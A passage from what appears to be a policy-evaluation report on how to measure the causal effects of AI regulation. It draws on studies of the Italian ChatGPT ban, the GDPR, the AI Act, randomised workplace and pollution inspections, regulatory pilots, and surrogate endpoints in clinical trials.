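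The main objection to both studies is that they calculate their margins of error from tens of thousands of developers, but the ban affected only one country, and anything else that happened in Italy that month affected all its developers together. Trials that assign whole teams have the same problem, but here only one group was treated. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested two placebo dates, one a week earlier and one before Easter 2022, and found no similar pattern. This is reassuring, but two dates are too few to show how much Italy's activity usually differs from its neighbours'.

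The ban also left people with ways to get AI assistance. Searches for software that hides a user's location jumped in Italy, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot. The estimates therefore describe the effect of the order, not of losing all AI assistance. A government considering a similar order would want that estimate, but it would also want to know whether the order achieved its purpose of protecting personal data, which neither study measured.

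### Why studies of the GDPR mostly measure costs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has given researchers much more time. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used investment data from 2014 to 2019. They compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that depend on it less, in both Europe and the United States. This design is a triple difference:

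(change in exposed European industries − change in less exposed European industries) − (the same difference in the US).

The first bracket removes anything that affected all European start-ups, such as a recession. Subtracting the second removes anything that affected data-heavy industries everywhere, such as a change in investors' preferences. If investment in Europe fell by 10% in data-heavy industries and rose by 5% in the others, while in the US it rose by 4% and 6% respectively, the estimate would be −15 − (−2) = −13 percentage points.

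Jin and colleagues found a 19.2% relative decline in financing rounds that involved US investors and no EU investors in exposed European industries. This does not mean that European start-ups received 19.2% less money. If a US investor responded to the GDPR by bringing in a European partner, the round would still happen but would no longer count in this category. An investor who moved from an exposed European industry to a less exposed one would be counted twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

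*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a review for Brookings, describes a paper covering 61 countries in which firms heavily exposed to EU markets saw profits fall by 8% on average and sales by 2%. It also cautions that most datasets include only start-ups that survive, and that spending on research and development can include compliance costs. A law that raises compliance costs could therefore appear to increase innovation.

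Researchers often study a law's effects on profits, sales and investment because these are already recorded for other reasons, while no comparable record exists of the privacy violations that a law prevented. Researchers who rely on existing data will therefore find many of a law's costs and few of its benefits, even if the benefits are larger. The same will happen with AI laws unless someone starts measuring safety before the laws take effect.

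### A synthetic control for the AI Act

Research on the EU's AI Act has the same bias towards economic outcomes. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) used 4.7 million patent applications to test whether several EU laws suppressed innovation. For the AI Act, it compared the EU with a synthetic EU, the mix of countries that best matched the EU's earlier AI patenting (50% United States, 22% United Kingdom, 19% South Korea and 10% Switzerland, rounded). Afterwards, the study's measure of AI patenting was 3.8 percentage points higher in the real EU than in the synthetic one.

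To judge whether a gap of that size is unusual, the study treated each of the 11 comparison countries in turn as if it had passed the law, and compared it with a synthetic version of itself. The EU's gap was the seventh largest of the 12, for a placebo p-value of 0.58 (7/12). For the GDPR, patenting in privacy technology was 4.6 points lower in the EU than in the synthetic EU. That gap was the third largest, for a p-value of 0.25.

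These tests could not have produced a result significant at the 5% level, however large the law's effect on AI research in Europe. With one treated jurisdiction among 12, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083.

| Jurisdictions, one of them treated | Smallest placebo p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.005 |

A p-value of 0.005 would require 200 jurisdictions, more than the number of countries in the United Nations. The calculation also assumes that every jurisdiction was equally likely to pass the law, which is implausible for the EU.

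Timing is a more basic problem. Tomić and Dragičević date the AI Act to its proposal in 2021 and have only one year of data after that. Patents filed in 2021 mostly reflect research that began earlier, and no company had to comply with the Act that year. The EU also announced large subsidies alongside the Act, including €43 billion for computer chips, so Tomić and Dragičević interpret their estimate as the combined effect of the Act and the subsidies. They conclude that the laws did not suppress innovation, but the evidence on the AI Act shows only that nobody has detected an effect yet.

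Their GDPR results also depend heavily on which outcome they measure. Patents in privacy technology grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the US. When they counted only patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which tend to be more valuable, growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the US.

### When firms say a law delayed them

Technology executives often describe the effects of EU law more confidently than any of these studies do. Tomić and Dragičević note that Elon Musk named the GDPR as the reason X restricts the use of European data for AI training, and that Meta and Apple made similar complaints about releasing AI products in Europe. Yet in the interview study *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), 10 of 11 participants said the AI Act had not yet noticeably affected how their companies used AI.

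Firms' own reports of a law's effects are not causal estimates. Suppose 60% of surveyed firms say that a law delayed their product by three months and the rest report no delay, for an average of 1.8 months. The surveyed firms' products come out five months late on average, compared with 4.5 months in a similar country without the law. If the two countries would otherwise have had the same delays, the law's effect is half a month. The firms may still be honest. Their lawyers did spend three months on compliance, but most of that work happened while the engineers were still finishing the product.

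The survey is still useful because it identifies the step that takes time. It could understate the harm, since it leaves out firms that abandoned their products or never started. Companies may also blame the law because they want weaker rules, or avoid complaining because they have just announced full compliance.

### Firms that stay just below a threshold

Many AI laws apply only to models or developers above a certain size. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes just above and just below such a threshold, as in the study of drunk drivers in Washington state.

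A developer can stop training a model slightly early to stay below a legal threshold, whereas drivers cannot control their blood alcohol to the second decimal place. Suppose ten firms are just above a threshold and ten are just below it, and each group has five careful firms with 2 serious product defects each and five careless firms with 6 each. The law has no effect on defects, so both groups average 4. If four of the careless firms above the threshold then shrink just enough to escape the law, the average falls to about 2.7 above the threshold and rises to about 4.6 below it, which makes the law appear to reduce defects.

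| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Average defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 5 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Just below the threshold | 5 | 9 | 4.6 |

The regulated firms now appear to have 42% fewer defects. This is selection bias again, and the threshold created it.

Researchers look for such clustering by counting firms on each side of the line. Here the count is 14 below and 6 above, which sounds suspicious, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time. With so few firms, even blatant avoidance is hard to prove. (If the clustering is clear, it is a finding in itself, because it shows that firms consider the rule costly enough to avoid.)

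Even a valid comparison would apply only to firms near the revenue threshold. The effect of SB 53 on a company with revenue of $510 million may be weak evidence of its effect on the largest developers, whose models are the main reason for the law.

### Comparing US states

States offer more comparisons than countries do. If five of the 50 states adopted the same law, there would be over two million possible sets of five adopters, so the smallest possible p-value would no longer be an obstacle. There is also plenty of legislation to study. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

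But those laws cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. Comparing states with and without "an AI law" would mix the effects of these different rules and reveal little about any one of them. A researcher needs several states with nearly the same rule, which shrinks the sample again.

States also influence each other. Preliminary results in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* suggest that a state is more likely to pass AI laws if its neighbours have done so, which makes neighbours a less suitable comparison group than they would otherwise be. The federal government also affects which subjects states legislate on. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 named child safety and data centres among the areas where federal law should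 not override the states, and there has since been substantial legislation on both. These subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway, but states that legislate where they expect no federal challenge are not a random sample.

Staggered start dates can also make comparisons between states misleading. Suppose a law reduces incidents by 10 in its first year and by another 10 in its second. State A adopts it in 2026 and state B in 2027. During 2027, incidents fall by 10 in B and by another 10 in A. Someone who used A as the comparison for B would conclude that the law has no effect. Evaluators can avoid this error by comparing each new adopter only with states that do not yet have the law, but few such states may remain as more adopt it.

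A law's official start date can also change. Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI systems from 1 February to 30 June 2026 so that legislators could consider concerns about its scope, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (March 2026). A researcher who kept the February date would count five months without legal obligations as part of the law's first year. If the law prevented 12 complaints a month once in force, the researcher would estimate an average of 7 a month for that year.

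### Why laws on frontier developers are harder to study

Laws such as SB 53 apply to very few companies, and those companies often fall under several laws at once. New York enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act requires large developers to have a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. No leading US developer is likely to remain outside all of these laws and serve as a comparison. Chinese developers might, but their access to chips and their domestic laws are different.

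Developers have time to act before a law takes effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect gradually over the following three years, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes. Suppose a developer would have spent 10% of its research budget on safety every year without the law, but raises this to 14% while preparing for it and to 15% after it takes effect. A study that uses the last year before the law takes effect as its baseline would find an effect of 1 percentage point instead of 5.

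An earlier baseline avoids this error but includes more unrelated events. For the AI Act, it would have to precede April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. Waiting for a law can also have its own effects. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen find more consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment than that the rules themselves do. If investment fell while companies waited and recovered once the rules were clear, the recovery would look like an effect of the law in a study that began during the wait.

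AI laws can also affect products sold outside the jurisdiction that passed them. The AI Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based, and a developer may find it cheaper to sell one compliant model everywhere than to maintain two. The more the Act reduces failures in the US, the more a comparison with the US will underestimate its effect in Europe. If the Act reduced serious failures from 10 to 6 per million uses in Europe and the same model went on sale in the US, failures would fall to 6 there too. Difference-in-differences would then estimate an effect of zero, although the Act had prevented 4 failures per million uses in both places.

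If the developer withheld the model from Europe instead, a researcher could measure a difference between Europeans and Americans. But that difference would be the effect of not having the model, not the effect of the law on the model's safety.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A safety law could make AI less safe, and a study that tests only for improvement would miss this. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen. In the model, one company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI system, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can spend money to make the system safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

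In a simple version, revenue equals the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. If the generalist adds g and the specialist adds s, their profits are

generalist: ½(g + s) − g²

specialist: ½(g + s) − s².

Without regulation, each company does best by adding 0.25. The product has a safety level of 0.50, and each earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

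Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.38, below its current 0.50. The generalist moves first and can exploit the rule by adding no safety. The specialist then has to add all 0.38 to stay in business, and will do so because its profit, 0.19 − 0.144, is still positive. The generalist earns 0.19 without spending anything, slightly more than before. The rule has therefore reduced safety from 0.50 to 0.38.

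Laufer and colleagues work through two examples, a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist and a pair of minimums for both companies. The other rows of this table also come from their formulas.

| Minimum for the specialist's product | Minimum for the generalist | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
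| 0.38 | None | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | None | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | None | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the last pair of rules, both companies also earn more than they did without regulation, 0.25 each. The law makes this outcome possible by making the specialist's promise credible. With a promise alone, the specialist would profit from cutting back once the generalist had invested.

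Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this kind of model, some weak minimum for the specialist reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. They do not show that real developers behave this way, and a generalist that also sells directly to the public or fears lawsuits would have other reasons to invest in safety. But the mechanism is plausible enough that an evaluator should test for harm as well as benefit.

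In the model, a minimum of 0.38 would make the finished product less safe, even though every specialist would comply and increase the safety they add by half. Evaluators who measured only compliance or the specialists' contributions would therefore think the rule had succeeded. They could detect the decline only by testing the finished product and comparing it with what it would have been without the rule. The decline would not be a reason to expect a strict rule to fail, since the strictest rules in the same model double the level of safety.

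## Randomised inspections, auditor assignment and regulatory pilots

Agencies that enforce laws sometimes choose at random which firms to inspect, although legislators do not decide this way which firms a law covers. Regulators of workplace safety and pollution have randomised inspections across hundreds or thousands of firms at a time. Their experience shows what a similar trial of AI oversight would need, and how much of it already exists.

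### Random safety inspections in California

Inspected workplaces often have more injuries than others, because inspectors go where accidents have happened. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector visits. Random selection avoids both problems, and between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the randomly inspected firms with 409 that had no such inspection. They matched each inspected firm to the eligible firm in the same industry and region of the state with the closest number of employees.

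The researchers measured injuries with workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that every firm has to keep, since an inspection does not change a firm's reasons for recording claims. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the firm to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace becomes safer. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) recalled that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal agency fined a few plants for poor records.

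| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The paper's abstract appears to give the first two intervals on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them to percentages. The employment result is strong because the interval excludes a loss much greater than half a percent. The evidence on sales is far weaker and compatible with a fall of 8%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

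The study fell short of a randomised trial because Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms at random, so they could not identify the firms that had been in the draw but not been picked. The US Department of Labor's review therefore classed the study as a well-conducted non-experimental design and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The control group might also include firms that were picked but never inspected. An agency could easily prevent this problem by saving the list before each draw.

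A later study of federal inspections had a control group chosen by lottery. OSHA, the federal agency, could not inspect every hazardous workplace, so it drew lots among those with high injury rates (*OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary*, 2014). Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. Being picked led to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work over four years (p = 0.07). But inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces picked, and they visited 24% of the others within the next three years. Dividing 3% by the 56-percentage-point difference in inspection rates suggests that an inspection prevented about 5% of these injuries, although this is rough because the control group's inspections came later. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness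 through Better Targeting*, estimate that each randomly allocated federal inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years.

The effect of one inspection was hard to estimate precisely even with thousands of workplaces, so an AI regulator should not expect a clear answer from a study of fifty firms.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, as is normal in most industries. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost up to 40,000 to carry out properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

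The state's pollution regulator let researchers test an alternative system on 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that 233 of them, chosen at random, entered the new system for two years.

| Part of the reform | What changed | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
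| Assignment | The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor went to which factory | Factories shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Payment | Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund | Factories withholding payment for bad news, and auditors skipping tests to save money |
| Backchecks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of auditors' readings, unannounced | Invented readings |
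| Accuracy pay (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | Carelessness as well as dishonesty |

The backchecks also gave the researchers a measure of actual pollution. The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they also backchecked a sample of control factories, whose auditors had not been told to expect this. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 factories across the treatment and control groups.

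Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the treated factories, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

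Treated factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Part of the result comes from a few control factories with extremely high readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those factories had long records of violations. The effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

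The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Factories far above the limit made most of the reductions, and many of them probably remained above it. This pattern fits the regulator's enforcement record. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit. Better information changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely. An AI audit law without such penalties might improve the reports without changing the products.

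Auditors reported more pollution at treated factories than at control factories because they had become more honest, even though actual pollution was lower. An evaluator who had only the audit reports would have wrongly concluded that the reform had failed.

The trial cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every treated factory got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. There was also some contamination, because auditors who had recently had a backcheck became more accurate at control factories. This would make the reform's measured effect on reporting too small.

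In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for the state's auditors, according to the evaluation funder 3ie. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* states that it is reasonable to expect similar results from adapted versions in other audit markets. The paper itself is more cautious, noting that its findings may not apply to other sectors. AI auditors also have an incentive to please paying clients. In New York, some had clients who paid for an audit of their hiring software and then declined to publish it. It is much less certain how AI companies would respond to more honest audits.

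### What a regulator loses by inspecting at random

In a second experiment, the same research team doubled the rate of inspections at some Gujarat factories and made the extra visits random. Compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator had been concentrating its own inspections on the factories it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half of all factories received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate from simulations that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues similarly estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with better targeting.

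A regulator can limit this loss by randomising only some of its inspections. Suppose it makes 100 a year, and a targeted inspection prevents three units of pollution but a random one prevents only one. If it allocates 20 by lottery, it prevents 260 units instead of 300, a 13% drop. In return, it learns what inspections achieve and may find offenders it had never suspected. Johnson and colleagues needed random inspections to work out which workplaces OSHA should have been targeting, so better targeting later can make up for the prevention lost during a temporary lottery. AI regulators have an additional reason to start with a lottery, because they have little experience to guide their targeting.

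### Which conditions AI regulators could meet

The studies in California and Gujarat depended on having many similar firms, an authority that controlled which firms were inspected or who inspected them, an outcome that could be measured without relying on the inspected firm's own reports, and too few inspectors to visit every firm. Companies that use AI to screen job applicants or treat patients meet these conditions much better than companies that build the most advanced models.

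| Condition | Users of hiring or medical AI | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar firms | Thousands, but far fewer software vendors | A handful |
| An authority that controls assignment | Possible where a law requires audits or licences | Harder, since outside evaluators usually negotiate access |
| An independently measured outcome | Test applications, patient records | Outside tests of models, though serious accidents are too rare to compare |
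| Too few inspectors for everyone | Yes | No, though there may be too few to repeat every test |

New York City could run a trial similar to Gujarat's under its hiring law. The city would randomly assign auditors to half of the covered employers, pay them from a common fund, and have a second team repeat one audit in five. Employers now choose their own auditors, so the rules would have to change. To measure the outcome, testers could send every employer's software the same set of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. Gender Shades similarly tested several companies' products on one set of photographs.

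The city would first need a list of covered employers, which it lacks because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Gujarat's regulator had no definitive list either. The researchers assigned 633 factories that looked eligible, then collected more detail and removed the ineligible ones from both groups by the same criteria, which left 473. The comparison stays fair if the criteria concern facts that the assignment cannot change. In New York, an employer assigned a strict auditor might claim that its software was exempt, so the city should settle eligibility before assigning auditors.

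Shared vendors are a bigger obstacle. Many employers lease the same software, so the city would have to assign whole vendors to groups rather than individual employers. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of employers with biased software would take about 290 employers per group if their results were independent. If each vendor served five employers in the trial and their results had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the trial would need about 870 employers per group. That is nearly 350 vendors across both groups, which may be more than the market has.

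Medical AI has better outcome data because hospitals already record deaths, readmissions and corrected prescriptions for other reasons, much as California's insurers recorded injuries. Evaluators would still have to check that the AI tool did not change how staff record these outcomes.

Randomly choosing which frontier developers to inspect makes little sense. With only six companies, even a perfect result could not be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a regulator that is seriously worried about their models should inspect all six. It could instead randomise the checks within each company. Suppose a developer reports the results of 50 safety tests and the regulator then repeats ten of them, chosen at random. If ten of the original results were false, the regulator would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The main benefit is probably that the developer would know this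 in advance. Such checks would show how far to trust the company's reports, but measuring whether they made its models safer would require a comparison with models developed without them.

### How to turn a pilot into an experiment

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test a product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. When a company leaves, the authority provides a report on what the company did and learned. These reports are descriptive evaluations. Comparing participants with other companies would not establish the sandbox's causal effect, because participants chose to apply. If a sandbox had more suitable applicants than places, the authority could allocate the places by lottery and follow both the admitted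 and the rejected companies.

A pilot of a single product can also loosen supervision in stages. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, on these terms:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample |

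This would be a sensible way to limit harm, but the numbers are small. If none of the first 100 patients received a dangerous prescription, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be 0.6%. (These are the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.)

The stages also have no control group. If physicians found mistakes in 4% of the first 100 prescriptions and 2% of the next 400, the system might have improved, later patients might have had simpler cases, or physicians might have checked less carefully once prescriptions had already gone out. Nobody could tell from those two figures whether it was safe to stop approving prescriptions in advance.

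The state could find out by changing the second stage. It would randomly assign each patient from the 101st onwards, with equal probability, to advance approval or later review. Dermatologists who did not know the assignments would judge every final prescription. With 200 patients in each group and mistakes in about 5% of prescriptions, the minimum detectable effect is about 6 percentage points. A trial of this size would reveal a serious deterioration but could miss a rise from 5% to 7%. Detecting that rise would take about 2,200 patients per group. The state could continue randomising for as long as necessary, provided that a doctor still reviewed every case promptly.

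That comparison would show what advance approval adds, but not whether the AI system treats acne as well as a doctor does. To test that, the pilot would need to randomly assign consenting patients to the AI system or to an ordinary appointment. Dermatologists could then compare photographs of their skin after 12 weeks. A trial among people who already have a doctor would miss most of the benefit to patients who could not otherwise get an appointment, since their alternative is no prescription at all.

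### What existing US law allows

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that US agencies need no new law to run such trials on AI systems they use themselves. The argument rests mainly on three bodies of law. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and measure results against them. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations of their significant programmes, and official guidance on that Act describes randomised trials and quasi-experiments as the gold standard for measuring impact. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes and tests before they buy.

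Colorado's labour department has shown that such a trial is possible. With Stanford researchers and the federal labour department, it tested a generative AI tool that helps staff establish the facts of benefit claims. The tool compared well with historical baselines and the staff liked it, but the randomised trial did not find the time savings that everyone had hoped for. An agency that relied on the baselines and the staff's opinions would probably have bought the tool for the wrong reason. (It may have made different reviewers' work more consistent, which could be worth paying for.)

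Agencies with the legal authority to run evaluations have so far run few of them. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI systems that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and screening of travellers, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. Fewer than five of the Treasury's more than 100,000 employees work full-time on evaluation. Contracts can also hinder evaluation. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that was about to license an AI product on terms that forbade any "test or review" of it. The school negotiated to have the clause removed.

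Ho and colleagues list "pilot testing and RCTs" together as able to establish causal effects. This overstates what pilots can show, because causal inference requires a control group, as they note, and a pilot may not have one. Their legal argument also mainly concerns AI that the government buys or uses. It does not establish a general power for agencies to impose different duties on private companies at random. A regulator would need authority to do that under the law it enforces.

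### Is it fair to treat firms differently by lottery?

Jacobzone and colleagues argue that random allocation can be the fairer choice when resources are limited. If a regulator can inspect only 200 of 1,000 similar firms, a lottery gives each firm the same one-in-five chance of inspection, and no firm can lower its chance by lobbying or knowing the right official. A firm picked for inspection can reasonably ask why its competitor was not, but 800 firms would go uninspected under any system. The regulator can also compensate the firms it picks, as in Gujarat, where the central fund paid for the treated factories' audits.

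Giving firms equal chances of inspection is fair only if they have similar claims to the regulator's attention. If workers report a dangerous machine or patients report wrong prescriptions, the regulator has to respond regardless of the lottery result. According to Levine, about half of US workplace safety inspections are responses to accidents or complaints. A trial can keep all of these inspections and randomise only routine visits, which is another reason control groups in such trials are seldom completely free of inspections.

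The people whom an inspection protects have more at stake than the firms do, and they usually have no say in the random assignment. Jacobzone and colleagues consider randomisation particularly justified when there is genuine uncertainty about whether a programme works. They recommend giving the control group the current standard of care, letting participants refuse, and using waiting lists or a staggered introduction, which delays access instead of denying it. A job applicant can hardly refuse to be in a trial that assigns auditors to employers, so the regulator should at least publish the trial plan and keep every existing legal protection.

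Scarcity cannot justify withholding a protection that is known to work and that everyone could have. If a vendor has a tested correction for software that gives patients the wrong dose, it should send the correction to every hospital immediately, since supplying one more costs almost nothing. Delaying it for half of them would not be acceptable just because they would all get it eventually. Gujarat's regulator would struggle to defend another trial in which some factories chose and paid their own auditors. It could instead keep the reform everywhere and randomise what remains uncertain, such as whether repeating 10% of readings keeps auditors as honest as repeating 20%.

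## How much causal evidence to require before acting

Trials of factory inspections could measure injuries and pollution because both were common. Serious AI accidents are rare, so a trial of a safeguard against them may need more companies than exist. If it does, regulators have to decide what weaker evidence to accept and whether to act before they have it.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose that 1% of companies have a serious AI incident each year and that a safeguard would reduce this to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many companies in each group:

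n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the incident rate without the safeguard and p₂ is the rate with it. The result is

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700.

The trial would need about 9,400 companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI in 2025. A trial with six of them in each group would have to run for nearly 800 years. Counting a model's millions of users instead of its developer would not help much, because one fault in the model can affect them all at once.

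When a safeguard halves a rare harm, the sample-size formula simplifies to about 47/p₁ per group, where p₁ is the control group's incident rate. The study therefore needs about 47 incidents in the control group, however long they take to occur. A regulator could wait for that many minor data leaks before acting, but not for that many disasters.

A record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Nine successes are compatible with a risk of failure of up to 28% per launch (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

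### When a proxy outcome misleads

The usual solution is to measure a proxy outcome that stands in for the harm. If outside testers find a dangerous fault in 20% of releases and a safeguard halves that share, a trial needs only about 200 releases per group. Medical researchers also use proxies to reduce the sample size they need. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of prostate cancer prevention that might have needed over 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. Using biopsy results instead reduced that number to about a third.

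A proxy can improve while the harm it stands for gets worse. Among people who have had a heart attack, those with irregular extra heartbeats are much more likely to die of heart problems. Three drugs suppressed these beats, and US regulators approved them for patients with severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether suppressing the extra beats reduced deaths.

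The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduces deaths among heart attack survivors. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, but they would have judged the drugs successful if they had measured only heartbeats.

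Fleming and DeMets give four reasons why proxies fail. Each could apply to a regulator that wants fewer AI accidents but measures completed risk reports.

| Why the proxy fails | How this could happen with risk reports |
|---|---|
| The proxy accompanies the harm but does not lead to it | Careful companies write good reports and have few accidents, but making a careless company write one changes nothing else |
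| The intervention affects only one of several causes of harm | Reports lead companies to test for misuse, while most accidents come from software faults |
| The intervention works without changing the proxy | Engineers fix faults because they expect questions, but the reports look the same as before |
| The intervention has a separate, harmful effect | Writing reports takes time away from testing |

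Writing a report can take time away from testing. Suppose testers have 400 hours for each release and find one serious fault every 50 hours, or eight in total. If the report takes 100 hours, they find six. Unless the report leads somebody to fix at least two other faults, the product will be no safer and may be more dangerous, even if every release has a completed report.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds similar gaps in disclosure laws. California requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. A developer can comply without changing how it collects or uses data, and the summary is hard for outsiders to check. For example, they cannot find out by questioning a model whether the people in its training data consented.

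### What would validate a proxy

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, explain that a proxy is valid only if people with worse proxy values suffer more harm and treatments that improve the proxy more also reduce the harm more. Extra heartbeats met only the first condition. Blood pressure meets both for the drugs that lower it, according to an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants.

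Many proxies in common use are much weaker. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer research in which 52% of the proxies had a correlation of 0.7 or less between a treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on survival. At a correlation of 0.7, treatments' effects on the proxy account for only about half of the variation in their effects on survival.

A proxy that is valid for one intervention may fail for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

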